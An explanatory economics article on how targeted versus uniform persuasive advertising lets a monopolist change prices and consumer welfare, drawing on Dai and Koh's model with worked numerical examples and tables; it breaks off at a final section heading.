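# Targeted and uniform persuasion: what precise audience targeting lets a seller do to consumers

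## The seller, the demand curve and two ways to persuade

Persuasive advertising raises what consumers are willing to pay for a product. Uniform persuasion raises it by the same amount for everyone, which is roughly what a newspaper or television campaign does when all consumers are about equally likely to see it. With targeted persuasion, the seller, or a platform that advertises on the seller's behalf, chooses how much to raise each consumer's willingness to pay, and can choose not to persuade some consumers at all. Economists compare the two by their effects on the price, the total gains from trade and how the seller and consumers share those gains.

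Precise targeting increases how much persuasion can harm or help consumers, depending on who controls it. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) analyze a market where the price without advertising is 0.50. A profit-seeking seller charges 0.57 if it can only advertise uniformly and about 0.82 if it can target precisely. Uniform advertising can only raise the price in this market, but someone who targeted the same kind of advertising for consumers' benefit could lower it to about 0.27.

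### A monopolist without advertising

A consumer's valuation is the most they would pay for one unit of the product. A consumer buys if their valuation is at least as high as the price, and the demand curve shows how many consumers buy at each price. In Dai and Koh's example, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so seven in ten consumers buy at a price of 0.3 and two in ten buy at a price of 0.8. The seller is a monopolist that posts a single price and has no production costs, so its revenue equals producer surplus. Consumer surplus is the difference between what the product is worth to its buyers and what they pay.

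| Price | Share who buy | Producer surplus | Consumer surplus | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.031 | 0.219 |

The seller sets a price of 0.5. Raising any price p slightly brings in the increase from everyone who still buys, a share 1 − p of the market, but loses the whole price p on each buyer who drops out. The gain is larger than the loss below 0.5 and smaller above it, so revenue peaks at 0.5. At that price, half the consumers buy, the seller earns 0.25, and the buyers keep 0.125, so the gains from trade are 0.375 out of a possible 0.5.

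The missing 0.125 is the usual welfare loss from monopoly, the value that the other half of the market would have got from a product that costs nothing to make. The seller excludes these consumers because a price low enough to attract them would also apply to everyone willing to pay more. Persuasion matters for efficiency because it can bring in some of the excluded consumers without a price cut.

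### Informing and persuading

Economists have long disagreed about why advertising works, and Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) sorts a century of their answers into three views. On the informative view, people learn from advertisements that a product exists, what it costs and how good it is. This makes it easier to compare products, so demand responds more to price and competition increases. On the persuasive view, advertising changes tastes and builds brand loyalty, so demand responds less to price and prices rise. On the complementary view, advertising adds to the enjoyment of the product, much as prestige adds to the pleasure of owning a watch.

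A single advertisement can do several of these things at once. In *De Gustibus*, a 1977 article arguing that economists should treat tastes as stable, Stigler and Becker pointed out that an honest offer to sell a dollar bill for ten cents is purely factual and also highly persuasive. They concluded that any difference between informative and persuasive advertising lies in purpose or effect, never in content. Dai and Koh separate the two by assuming, in their main model, that advertising carries no information about the product and simply increases what people will pay. They don't commit to a psychological mechanism but mention several candidates, including anchoring on a recommendation, emphasis on a product's attractive features, and the liking that comes from familiarity alone.

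### The cost of moving a valuation

Dai and Koh write c(x, y) for the cost of raising one consumer's valuation from x to y. In the example this cost is 2(y − x)², so a lift of 0.1 costs 0.02 and a lift of 0.3, three times as large, costs 0.18, nine times as much. The first small increase costs almost nothing, and each further increase of the same size costs more than the last. The last step up to 0.7 therefore costs less for a consumer who started at 0.6 than for one who started at 0.4. The total cost is the sum of the costs for each consumer, with no discount for persuading more people. Dai and Koh justify this by arguing that tailoring an advertisement to a person now costs almost nothing, and that most of the expense lies in reaching people.

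An advertising plan is a rule that assigns a final valuation to each original valuation. Under uniform persuasion, the rule adds the same amount to everyone's valuation, so the whole demand curve shifts outward in parallel. Economists analysed persuasive advertising in roughly this way from Dorfman and Steiner in 1954 to Dixit and Norman in 1978. Targeted persuasion allows any rule that doesn't lower anyone's valuation. The designer, who chooses the plan and may be the seller, a platform or a regulator, can therefore turn the original demand curve into any other curve that never lies below it, if the budget allows.

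Suppose the seller keeps the price at 0.5 and wants to win the consumers whose valuations lie between 0.4 and 0.5. A uniform campaign has to raise everyone's valuation by 0.1, which costs 0.02, and most of that money is spent on people who would have bought anyway or who still won't buy. A targeted campaign reaches only that tenth of the market and raises each person's valuation exactly to 0.5, so someone at 0.48 is raised by 0.02 and someone at 0.41 by 0.09. This produces the same sales for about 0.0007, a thirtieth of the cost. The uniform campaign also makes existing buyers willing to pay more, but even at the new best price of 0.55, the seller would take in only 0.0025 of extra revenue.

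A designer who can target can still choose the plan "add 0.1 to everyone", so the ability to target never leaves the designer worse off by his or her own standard. Consumers may not gain, since that standard may be the seller's profit. The designer first chooses the plan, the seller then sets the most profitable price for the new demand curve, and consumers buy or decline. Because the seller sets the price, a designer who wants a low one has to shape demand so that a low price is the most profitable.

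All this assumes that the designer knows each person's valuation exactly and can move it precisely where intended. Dai and Koh acknowledge that real advertising is noisier, and present their analysis as the limiting case that advertising might approach as data improve and technology becomes more persuasive.

### One price for everybody

Dai and Koh give two reasons why the seller does not charge each consumer according to their valuation, even though somebody knows every valuation. A large platform may have this knowledge while the seller who sets the price has no access to it. Or the seller may know enough but hold back for fear of what customers would think of a seller that charges different people different prices for the same thing.

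Dai and Koh also defend the single-price assumption by pointing to practice. Uniform prices are the norm in physical shops, and personal prices still looked relatively scarce online when they revised the paper in September 2025. Targeted advertising, by contrast, was widespread, and American spending on online advertising had roughly tripled from 91 billion dollars in 2017 to 271 billion in 2022. For prices, they cite a 2016 study by Cavallo and Rigobon, which found that online and offline prices were remarkably similar. This evidence is indirect, because a seller could broadly match its online and offline prices while giving personal discounts that the comparison would miss. Still, the assumption describes most markets tolerably well. A seller who could set individual prices would face a different problem, because under a single price, advertising to one consumer changes the price that everybody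 pays.

### Which valuation counts

Once advertising has changed what people will pay, consumer surplus can be measured in two ways. Suppose advertising raises a consumer's valuation from 0.4 to 0.7, and the consumer buys at a price of 0.6. Ex-ante consumer surplus is the original valuation minus the price, 0.4 − 0.6, a loss of 0.2. Ex-post consumer surplus is the final valuation minus the price, 0.7 − 0.6, a gain of 0.1. Using the ex-ante measure means regarding the purchase as a mistake that the seller induced, while using the ex-post measure means counting the added 0.3 as real enjoyment. The seller receives 0.6 in either case. Economists in this setting measure the gains from trade at original valuations, which gives 0.4, or 0.22 after the advertising cost of 0.18.

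The targeted campaign that won the consumers between 0.4 and 0.5 at an unchanged price earns the seller 0.05 more, but its effect on consumers also depends on the measure used. On the ex-post measure, consumer surplus stays at 0.125, since the new buyers pay exactly what they have come to think the product is worth. On the ex-ante measure, it falls to 0.12, because the new buyers all pay more than their original valuations. The gains from trade still rise from 0.375 to 0.42, before the tiny advertising cost, because production is free and any additional sale adds to the total, even one that leaves the buyer worse off.

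Dorothea Braithwaite, one of the first economists to treat advertising as persuasion, made this point more generally in 1928. As Bagwell recounts, Braithwaite measured consumers' gains by their original demand and showed that when a monopolist's advertising shifts demand outward, consumers can gain only if the price falls. At an unchanged price, the old buyers neither gain nor lose, and the new buyers lose because the product is worth less to them than they pay. Even a lower price may not be enough, because the old buyers' savings have to exceed the new buyers' losses.

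John Kenneth Galbraith is the best-known advocate of the view behind the ex-ante measure. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) wrote, "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He imagined a man assailed every morning by demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. We might applaud the effort to find him shirts, until we learn that he had cultivated the demons himself. Galbraith was criticizing the priority that rich societies give to output in general, and the economists' measure is much milder. It counts in full the 0.4 that the consumer would have paid unprompted and excludes only the 0.3 that advertising added.

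Stigler and Becker quoted Galbraith to contradict him. In their account, people want jewellery for things like social prestige, which a household produces from jewellery, advertising and its own time. An advertisement makes each piece of jewellery yield more prestige, so prestige becomes cheaper and the household buys more jewellery, even though its tastes have not changed. If that is right, the final valuation is the true one. But Stigler and Becker allowed that the household might believe "correctly or incorrectly" that it is getting more prestige. Where the belief is wrong, the extra willingness to pay reflects an error, and ex-post surplus overstates what the buyer receives.

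Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat advertisements as something people consume. An advertisement is a complement that makes the product more desirable, and Murphy compared the pair to films and popcorn in an interview for Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*. Preferences again stay fixed, and observed demand is again the right basis for judging welfare. But the theory does not imply that advertising makes people happier. Becker and Murphy thought many advertisements lower utility while raising demand, by provoking envy, anxiety or guilt that the product then relieves.

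That possibility complicates the ex-post measure. Suppose the advertisement in the example makes the consumer feel worse by 0.3, and the product removes the feeling. Willingness to pay rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so buying at 0.6 is sensible. But the consumer is 0.2 worse off than if they had never seen the advertisement, which matches the ex-ante figure. Stable preferences are therefore not enough to justify using ex-post surplus to measure what advertising does for people, because the advertisement must also do no harm of its own.

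Dai and Koh compute results for both measures and decline to say which is correct. They remark that as technologies for shaping preferences improve, we have more reason to suspect that what people buy is a poor guide to what is good for them. That seems fair, and it favours the ex-ante measure for manipulative advertising. The ex-post measure is more natural for a fashion brand whose customers knowingly pay for the image.

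### Moving valuations and moving beliefs

Two families of models are relevant to comparing targeted and uniform persuasion. In the first, which includes Dai and Koh's main model, the designer pays to change valuations directly. The second is Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Persuasion*. There the persuader cannot change tastes, but chooses what information the other side will receive, commits to that choice and cannot lie about the result. The other side knows all this and draws the correct conclusions. *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow's (2009) survey of the empirical evidence, also separates models in which messages change beliefs from models in which they change preferences, and uses "persuasion" for both.

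The two families differ most in whether a designer can raise consumers' average valuation. Suppose a product is worth 1 to the people it suits and nothing to the rest, and a consumer thinks there is an even chance that it suits them. The consumer will pay up to 0.5. In the first family, a designer with enough money can raise that figure to 0.7 for every such consumer. In the second, no designer can do this, because consumers' beliefs have to be right on average. If some news raises a consumer's estimate to 0.7, other news that could have arrived instead must lower it below 0.5. Information can change only how widely valuations are spread around the same average.

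The dispute over how to measure welfare largely disappears in the second family too. A consumer who buys after good news may find that the product does not suit them, but on average buyers get what they expected, so their estimates when they buy are an unbiased measure of what they receive. When information harms consumers, it does so through the price or by leaving them without enough information to tell a good match from a bad one.

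## What a profit-seeking seller does with each kind of advertising

A monopolist that can pay to raise consumers' valuations of its product must choose how much to advertise and what to charge. These choices depend on each other because advertising makes a higher price more profitable, and a higher price justifies spending more on advertising to win each extra sale. Economists worked out this joint choice for uniform persuasion in the 1950s, but for targeted persuasion only recently.

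### The same lift for everyone

Dorfman and Steiner (1954), in *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality*, derived the classic rule for how much to advertise, and Bagwell begins the theory of monopoly advertising with their model. At a given price, the seller advertises until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of profit on extra sales. It also sets the usual monopoly price, at which the markup as a share of the price equals 1 divided by the price elasticity (the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1 percent). Together, these conditions mean the last dollar of advertising brings in extra revenue, in dollars, equal to the elasticity. A seller with no production costs sets its price where the elasticity is 1, so its last dollar of advertising brings in one dollar of revenue.

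The conventional assumption, according to Buehler and Halbheer (2011), is that persuasive advertising affects everyone's willingness to pay equally, but the rule does not require this.

In the running example, suppose the seller raises every valuation by d. A consumer then buys at price p if their original valuation was at least p − d, so a share 1 − p + d of the market buys. Revenue is p(1 − p + d), which is highest at a price of (1 + d)/2, where it equals (1 + d)²/4. The campaign costs 2d². As d increases, revenue rises at a rate of (1 + d)/2 and cost at a rate of 4d. Profit is highest where these rates are equal, at d = 1/7.

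The price is therefore 4/7, or about 0.571, and four consumers in seven buy. Revenue is 0.327 and advertising costs 0.041, so profit is 0.286, compared with 0.25 without advertising. Ex-ante consumer surplus falls from 0.125 to 0.082, which is slightly more than the seller gains. Consumers who would have bought anyway pay 0.071 more, and the new buyers, whose original valuations lie between 0.429 and 0.5, pay more than the product was worth to them.

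### The dispute over excessive advertising

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976; journal version 1978), Dixit and Norman concluded that the market produces more advertising than is good for society, even when the outcome is judged by consumers' tastes after the advertising rather than before it. They counted the seller's profit as part of welfare. In their analysis, the case is stronger under oligopoly than under monopoly, and stronger still under monopolistic competition, where many firms sell slightly different products.

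The argument that a monopolist advertises too much depends on advertising raising the price. Part of the seller's return on its last dollar of advertising is profit on extra sales, and the rest comes from charging more to people who would have bought anyway. The higher price they pay only moves money from buyers to the seller, so that last dollar brings society less than a dollar of benefit, and society would gain if the seller advertised less. Some advertising can still be worthwhile, because a monopolist sells too little without it and advertising increases sales.

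Both effects appear in the running example. The best uniform lift, with advertising cost deducted and the seller free to set its price, is 1/17 (about 0.06) judged by consumers' original valuations and about 0.08 judged by the valuations they hold after the seller's own campaign. The seller chooses 0.14, so it advertises too much by either standard.

Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the argument can fail when there is more than one consumer. The argument assumes that the units sold before the campaign went to the people who would want them most after it. If a campaign changes who wants the product most, it also helps those people get it, and Dixit and Norman left out this gain. A lift of 1/7 for everyone preserves the ranking of consumers, so the objection doesn't apply to the example, which still supports Dixit and Norman.

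The conclusion is more vulnerable to the objection that neither of Dixit and Norman's standards counts the change in tastes as a benefit. Both use one fixed set of tastes to evaluate more or less advertising. If advertising adds real enjoyment, the extra valuation is a social benefit, and the best uniform lift in the example rises to 3/13, or about 0.23. The seller then advertises too little. Whether a monopolist advertises too much therefore depends less on the market than on whether the final valuations reflect a benefit that the advertising created.

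Dixit and Norman also modelled a uniform lift that multiplies all valuations by the same factor. Dai and Koh work out this version for a seller without production costs. The best price rises by the same factor as the valuations, so the same people buy and each pays more. Dai and Koh prove that targeting still leads to a higher price than the uniform campaign when valuations are evenly spread and the cost of proportional increases is quadratic.

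### Whom a targeting seller persuades

Of all the advertising plans open to a seller that can target, the best one sets a price and a lower cutoff, raises the valuation of every consumer who starts between the two to exactly the price, and leaves all other valuations unchanged. Dai and Koh's Theorem 1 shows this for every designer who dislikes spending on advertising and never objects to more producer surplus or more ex-ante consumer surplus.

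If the price is 0.5, raising a consumer's willingness to pay from 0.2 to 0.4 gains the seller nothing, because that person still does not buy. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 produces a sale, but raising it to 0.5 would have produced the same sale for less money. Advertising to a consumer at 0.7 is also a waste, since that person would have bought anyway. On the ex-ante measure, none of the extra willingness to pay counts as a benefit to the consumer.

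Raising people's valuations above the price also tempts the seller to charge more. Suppose a designer wants a price of 0.5 and raises everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 to exactly 0.5. The seller earns 0.35 at that price and less than 0.25 at any higher one, so it charges 0.5. If the designer raised the same people to 0.6 instead, the seller would charge 0.6 and earn 0.36. A seller that designs its own advertising can choose the higher price, so the argument from waste is enough for its own plan. But a different designer who wants to keep the price low has to avoid creating this temptation.

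The designer still has to decide which non-buyers to persuade. Every new buyer pays the same price, so the designer prefers those who cost the least to persuade. Dai and Koh assume that the last step up to a given valuation costs less for someone who starts closer to it, so the cheapest way to win any number of extra customers is to start with those whose valuations are just below the price and work downwards. These customers also lose the least, because their original valuations are the highest among the non-buyers.

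The proof formalizes this reasoning by comparing two plans. The first is any plan that keeps consumers in their original order of willingness to pay. Dai and Koh show separately that an optimal plan never reverses this order. The second plan produces the same number of sales at the same price, but raises willingness to pay only among the non-buyers closest to that price, and only up to it. It costs the seller less unless the two plans are identical. Revenue is unchanged, and ex-ante consumer surplus is no lower.

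The seller will not change its price under the new plan. Just below the price, demand is flat, so a small cut would lose revenue without attracting any new buyers. Above the price and below the cutoff, demand is back at its original level, which is never higher than demand under the old plan, so any alternative price that was unattractive before still is. Since this argument works for any starting plan, every optimal plan must have the cutoff form.

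As a result, everyone who receives advertising buys, so it makes no difference in this model whether the seller pays for each person reached or only for each sale. Dai and Koh also allow some consumers to be easier to persuade than others. The plan keeps the same form, but the cutoff is lower for these consumers, so the seller advertises to them even when they want the product less.

### From 0.57 to 0.82

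Theorem 1 reduces the seller's problem to two numbers. Proposition 1 gives the cutoff for any price p: the seller persuades a consumer with original valuation x as long as the cost c(x, p) is no more than p, the revenue from the sale. If k(p) is the lowest valuation that passes this test and F(x) is the share of consumers with original valuations below x, the seller chooses the price that maximizes

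p · [1 − F(k(p))] − ∫ c(x, p) dF(x), with the integral running from k(p) to p.

The first term is revenue and the second is the total cost of raising everyone between the cutoff and the price. In the example, the cutoff condition is 2(p − k)² = p. If the seller increases the price slightly, all buyers, a share 1 − k, pay the increase, but the seller must raise each persuaded consumer a little further. The marginal cost of a lift from x to p is 4(p − x), which adds up to 2(p − k)² over all persuaded consumers. At the best price, the extra revenue equals the extra cost, so the price condition is 1 − k = 2(p − k)².

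Together, the two conditions give p = 1 − k and 2(2p − 1)² = p, so the price is 0.820 and the cutoff is 0.180. At the cutoff, the seller spends 0.82 to persuade a consumer to pay 0.82 for something the consumer originally valued at 0.18.

| | No advertising | Uniform | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.820 |
| Share who buy | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.820 |
| Revenue (producer surplus) | 0.250 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
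| Advertising cost | 0 | 0.041 | 0.175 |
| Net profit | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.498 |
| Ex-ante consumer surplus | 0.125 | 0.082 | −0.189 |
| Ex-post consumer surplus | 0.125 | 0.163 | 0.016 |
| Gains from trade, before advertising cost | 0.375 | 0.408 | 0.484 |
| Gains from trade, after advertising cost | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.309 |

Without advertising, a price of 0.82 would leave the seller with only 18 percent of the market. Targeting lets it charge that price and keep the customers who would otherwise leave. An ordinary monopolist limits its price because raising it drives customers away. Here the seller can pay to persuade those customers to stay, so the cost of persuasion limits the price instead.

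Eighteen percent of consumers buy without persuasion, 64 percent buy because of it, and 18 percent do not buy. The unpersuaded buyers keep a total surplus of 0.016, while the persuaded buyers lose a total of 0.205 on the ex-ante measure. Many of the persuaded buyers, those with original valuations between 0.5 and 0.82, would have bought at the old price of 0.5, and the seller persuades them only so that they will accept the higher price. Compared with no advertising, about half of the total loss to consumers falls on people who would have bought anyway and half on people who would not have bought.

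On the ex-post measure, consumers persuaded by targeted advertising break even, because the seller raises their valuations to exactly the price and has no reason to raise them further. Only the 18 percent whom the seller leaves alone have any surplus left. The uniform campaign, by contrast, increases ex-post surplus, because it raises existing buyers' valuations by more than it raises the price.

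### Reach

The two solutions have more in common than the table shows. The reach r of a campaign is the price minus the lowest original valuation among the buyers. For a uniform campaign, this is how much the seller raises everyone's valuation. Let the cost of a lift be a(y − x)², where a = 2 in the running example and a is always at least 1 so that the targeted price never goes above 1.

Because consumers are evenly spread, the cost of either campaign depends only on its reach. It is ar² for a uniform campaign and ar³/3 for a targeted one. For a given reach, both sellers earn revenue p(1 − p + r), so both choose the price (1 + r)/2 and sell to a share (1 + r)/2 of the market. Ex-ante consumer surplus is then (1 − 3r)(1 + r)/8 in both cases. The only difference is how far each seller chooses to reach. Increasing the reach slightly brings in (1 + r)/2 at the margin and costs 2ar with uniform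 advertising or ar² with targeting, so the conditions are

- for uniform persuasion, 1 + r = 4ar;
- for targeted persuasion, 1 + r = 2ar².

With a = 2, the reach is 1/7 for the uniform campaign and 0.64 for the targeted one.

At least on the ex-ante measure and in a market like this, targeting therefore harms consumers by making such deep persuasion affordable, not through selectivity itself. A uniform campaign with a reach of 0.64 would lead to the same price, the same buyers and the same loss to consumers, but no seller would run it because it would cost 0.82 and bring in only 0.67 in revenue.

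Targeting cuts costs by the largest proportion in small campaigns, because few people need any lift when the reach is short. A targeted campaign with reach r costs r/3 times as much as a uniform one with the same reach. The earlier campaign to win the consumers between 0.4 and 0.5 has a reach of 0.1, so the targeted version costs one thirtieth as much as the uniform one.

| Cost factor a | Uniform price | Targeted price | Targeted price increase as a multiple of the uniform one | Ex-ante surplus, uniform | Ex-ante surplus, targeted |
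|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.820 | 4.5 | 0.082 | −0.189 |
| 6 | 0.522 | 0.667 | 7.7 | 0.113 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.513 | 0.625 | 9.8 | 0.118 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.537 | 29.2 | 0.124 | 0.105 |

Ex-ante consumer surplus falls to zero when the reach is one third. A uniform campaign has that reach only when the cost of persuasion falls to a = 1, but a targeted campaign has it at a = 6. At any cost below a = 6, consumers as a group would be better off if the targeted product were not on sale.

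### Gains from trade and the cost of persuasion

Before subtracting the cost of advertising, the gains from trade rise from 0.375 to 0.408 with uniform persuasion and to 0.484 with targeting, close to the maximum of 0.5. If advertising were free to society, targeting would nearly eliminate the inefficiency of monopoly while making consumers much worse off.

Subtracting the cost of advertising reverses the ranking, leaving net gains of 0.375 without advertising, 0.367 with uniform persuasion and 0.309 with targeting. The seller receives 0.82 from a sale and will spend up to that much to get it, but the sale creates only as much value as the buyer's original valuation. Persuading anyone whose original valuation is between 0.18 and 0.38 costs more than the product is worth to them. These figures treat all advertising spending as resources used up. If some of it is profit for a platform, that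 portion is a transfer and society loses less.

The reversal also depends on the cost factor, a. Under a uniform campaign, net gains are 3/8 − 3r²/8, which is below the no-advertising level of 3/8 for any positive reach. Under a targeted campaign, they are 3/8 + r/12 − 7r²/24, which is above 3/8 as long as the reach is less than 2/7, or equivalently when a is greater than about 7.9. At a = 10, for example, targeting raises net gains slightly, to 0.378, because the seller persuades only people fairly close to the price, which is cheap to do. Consumers still lose, with an ex-ante surplus of 0.039 instead of 0.125. So when persuasion is expensive, targeting can be more efficient than uniform advertising but worse for consumers.

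### Beyond evenly spread valuations

Dai and Koh's Proposition 3 extends the comparison to other markets under three assumptions. First, the cost of persuasion depends only on the distance a valuation moves. Second, the density of valuations is decreasing, meaning that the number of consumers never rises as valuations increase. Evenly spread valuations just satisfy this condition. Third, the hazard rate is increasing, meaning that as the price rises, each further small increase drives away a larger fraction of the remaining buyers.

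Under these assumptions, the targeted price is higher than the uniform price, which is at least as high as the price without advertising. Ex-post consumer surplus is lower with targeting than with either uniform advertising or none. On the ex-ante measure, consumers are worse off with uniform advertising than with none, and worse off still with targeting if the targeting seller sells at least as many units as the uniform one. Otherwise, targeting might induce fewer mistaken purchases, which could offset the higher price. The condition holds in the running example, where the targeting seller sells to 82 percent of the market and the uniform seller to 57 percent.

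The proof first shows that the largest lift in a targeted campaign is bigger than the lift in a uniform one. A uniform seller raises valuations until the marginal cost of lifting everyone further equals the share of consumers who buy, which is at most 1. A targeting seller pays for a further lift only for the people it persuades, and most of them need a smaller lift than the person at the cutoff. Their marginal costs must add up to the share who buy, so the marginal cost at the cutoff must be more than 1. Marginal cost rises with the size of the lift, so the lift at the cutoff must be bigger than the uniform lift. In the example, the marginal cost is 0.57 for the uniform seller and 2.56 at the targeting seller's cutoff. The bigger lift could mean a lower cutoff instead of a higher price, but the proof rules this out using the density and hazard-rate assumptions.

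Dai and Koh also examine what happens as persuasion becomes expensive. With a quadratic cost, both price increases shrink to zero, but the uniform one shrinks faster, so the ratio of the targeted increase to the uniform one grows without bound. In the market shown in the table above, the ratio is about 2.8 times the square root of a when a is large. This shows how much more efficient targeting is for small amounts of persuasion, but it does not imply a large effect on consumers. At a = 100, the targeted price is only 0.037 above the price without advertising.

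Dai and Koh computed the outcomes numerically for two families of demand curves: the beta distribution, which keeps valuations within fixed limits and can concentrate them around the middle, and the exponential, which has many low valuations and a long tail of high ones. Targeting again gave the highest price, even for a beta distribution that violates the decreasing-density condition. They report that targeting roughly doubles the extra profit a seller gets from advertising.

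The factor is much larger in the running example, where uniform persuasion increases net profit by 0.036 and targeted persuasion increases it by 0.248, almost seven times as much. The factor depends on how expensive persuasion is relative to what consumers would pay without it. When persuasion is expensive, a uniform campaign is hardly worth running, so the gain from targeting is large by comparison. If persuasion is cheap, a uniform seller can afford to raise everyone's willingness to pay substantially, and the savings from targeting matter less. If the cost factor in the example falls from 2 to 1/3, the profit gain from targeted persuasion is about twice the uniform gain, and at 0.1 it is only 1.2 times as large.

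The same holds for exponential demand. With Dai and Koh's cost for that case, (y − x)², the equations give a factor of about two when the average original valuation is 0.2 and about ten when it is 1. So "roughly doubles" fits markets where persuasion is cheap compared with the price, but understates the advantage of targeting where persuasion is expensive.

### Raising the price through memory

A seller can also raise the price by influencing consumers' beliefs, even if they understand what it is doing. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a monopolist selling to a representative consumer who does not know whether the product is a good match. The consumer has seen favourable and unfavourable evidence but recalls only some of it. Advertising makes favourable memories easier to recall and unfavourable ones harder. The consumer knows this and corrects for it, so advertising cannot change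 the average belief.

A version with a single memory shows how the price can rise anyway. Suppose a good match is worth 1, a bad match is worth 0, and both are equally likely. The consumer has one piece of evidence, which is right 80 percent of the time. Without manipulation, they recall it with probability 0.6. They are willing to pay 0.8 if they recall favourable evidence, 0.2 if they recall unfavourable evidence, and 0.5 if they recall nothing. With no production cost, the seller's best price is 0.5. The consumer buys at that price with probability 0.7, so the seller expects to earn 0.35.

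Now suppose advertising raises the chance of recalling a favourable memory to 0.9 and lowers that of an unfavourable one to 0.3. The consumer holds the favourable belief with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3. If nothing comes to mind, they reason that a favourable memory would probably have surfaced if there were one, and will pay only 0.275. Average willingness to pay is still 0.5, but the seller now does best by charging 0.8, which brings in 0.36. At the old price of 0.5, the manipulation would have reduced sales.

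Leung proves more generally that manipulation raises the price when consumers have many memories. A very favourable belief requires many favourable recollections, and manipulation makes each of them more likely. It therefore increases the number of enthusiastic consumers and lowers the hazard rate among them, so the seller loses a smaller fraction of its buyers when it raises the price. The proof requires the number of memories to follow a Poisson distribution, the strength of the evidence to vary continuously, and profit under manipulation to have a single peak as the price varies. Production must also be expensive enough that only consumers with very favourable beliefs would buy at any profitable price.

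These conditions fit cars and luxury goods better than everyday products. Leung cites a 2021 study by Guitart and Stremersch, which found that emotional content in television advertisements increased sales more for expensive cars than for cheap ones. This is consistent with the model's prediction about where manipulation is profitable, but the finding is about sales and does not show whether such advertising raises prices.

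## How targeting can push the price down

A monopolist keeps its price high because a cut would attract too few new buyers to make up for what existing buyers would save. A designer who can target advertising precisely can create more buyers at a lower price. If enough people become willing to pay that price but no more, it earns the seller as much as the old one did, and everyone who would have bought anyway pays less. Suppose the designer wants to maximize ex-ante consumer surplus net of advertising costs, while the seller charges whatever price earns it the most.

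### Making a low price worth charging

In the running example, the seller earns 0.25 at its usual price of 0.5. At a price of 0.4, six in ten consumers would buy and it would earn 0.24. The seller needs another 2.5 percent of consumers to make up the difference, so the designer raises every valuation between 0.375 and 0.4 to 0.4. This costs about 0.00001 in total. The half of consumers who used to pay 0.5 now save 0.1 each, and those with valuations between 0.4 and 0.5 now buy too, without any persuasion.

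A little persuasion is enough because revenue hardly changes near its peak. Cutting the price from 0.5 by a small amount e costs the seller only e² in revenue but saves each existing buyer e. The designer can make up for the seller's loss by persuading very few people. The best plan for consumers therefore always includes some price cut, as Dai and Koh prove in their Proposition 2.

### The best plan for consumers

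The plan has the same form as the seller's own: everyone between a cutoff k and the price p rises to exactly p, and nobody else's valuation changes. Demand at prices above p is therefore the same as before advertising. If the seller decides to charge more than p, which economists call an upward deviation, it can do no better than return to its old price. Writing p₀ for that price and F(x) for the share of consumers with original valuations below x, the seller accepts the low price if

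p · [1 − F(k)] ≥ p₀ · [1 − F(p₀)].

Under the best plan the two sides are equal. If the seller strictly preferred the low price, the designer could stop persuading the consumers closest to the cutoff, who cost the most to persuade and lose the most by buying. Each target price thus has its own cutoff, and the designer only has to choose the price that maximizes

∫ (x − p) dF(x) − ∫ [(p − x) + c(x, p)] dF(x),

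where the first integral covers everyone above p and the second covers everyone from k to p. The first is what the unpersuaded buyers gain. The second adds up the persuaded buyers' losses and the cost of advertising to them.

In the example, the seller must earn 0.25, so p(1 − k) = 0.25 and k = 1 − 1/(4p). Buyers therefore pay 0.25 in total at every target price. Ex-ante consumer surplus is the gains from trade minus 0.25, so any increase in those gains goes entirely to consumers. If advertising were free, the designer would choose a price of 0.25, at which everyone buys.

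Because advertising costs (2/3)(p − k)³, the designer stops slightly earlier, when the last buyer's original valuation equals the extra advertising needed to include that buyer:

k = 2(p − k)²(1 − 4p²).

The final factor appears because each additional buyer also allows a slightly lower price, which reduces the lift the other persuaded consumers need. The solution is a price of 0.266 and a cutoff of 0.061.

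| | No advertising | Best plan for consumers | Seller's own targeted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.500 | 0.266 | 0.820 |
| Share who buy | 0.500 | 0.939 | 0.820 |
| Producer surplus | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.673 |
| Ex-ante consumer surplus | 0.125 | 0.248 | −0.189 |
| Advertising cost | 0 | 0.006 | 0.175 |
| Gains from trade, before advertising cost | 0.375 | 0.498 | 0.484 |
| Gains from trade, after advertising cost | 0.375 | 0.492 | 0.309 |

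Charging slightly more than 0.266 would lose the seller 22 percent of its buyers, and charging slightly less would gain it no buyers. The seller would earn as much only at the old price, 0.5. Dai and Koh assume that a seller with two equally profitable prices picks the lower one. A designer who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can persuade a few more people, so that the seller earns strictly more at the low price.

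The plan also maximizes the total gains from trade after advertising cost. For any set of buyers, advertising costs least at the lowest price the seller will accept, because it then has to raise persuaded consumers' willingness to pay by the smallest amount. That price leaves the seller with 0.25. So a designer who cared only about the total would choose the same plan as one who cared only about consumers.

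The plan weakens surprisingly little when persuasion is expensive. The results below are for a lift from x to y that costs a(y − x)², where a is 2 in the running example.

| Cost factor a | Price, seller's own plan | Price, best plan for consumers | Share persuaded under consumers' plan | Ex-ante consumer surplus under consumers' plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.266 | 0.206 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.292 | 0.148 | 0.240 |
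| 100 | 0.537 | 0.343 | 0.072 | 0.213 |

When persuasion is fifty times as expensive as in the running example, a profit-seeking seller can use it to raise the price by only 0.037, but a designer working for consumers can still lower it by 0.157. To raise the price, the seller has to pay to persuade every customer it would otherwise lose. The designer only has to persuade enough new buyers to make the lower of two prices more profitable for the seller, and the two prices already earn similar amounts.

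### Who pays for the lower price

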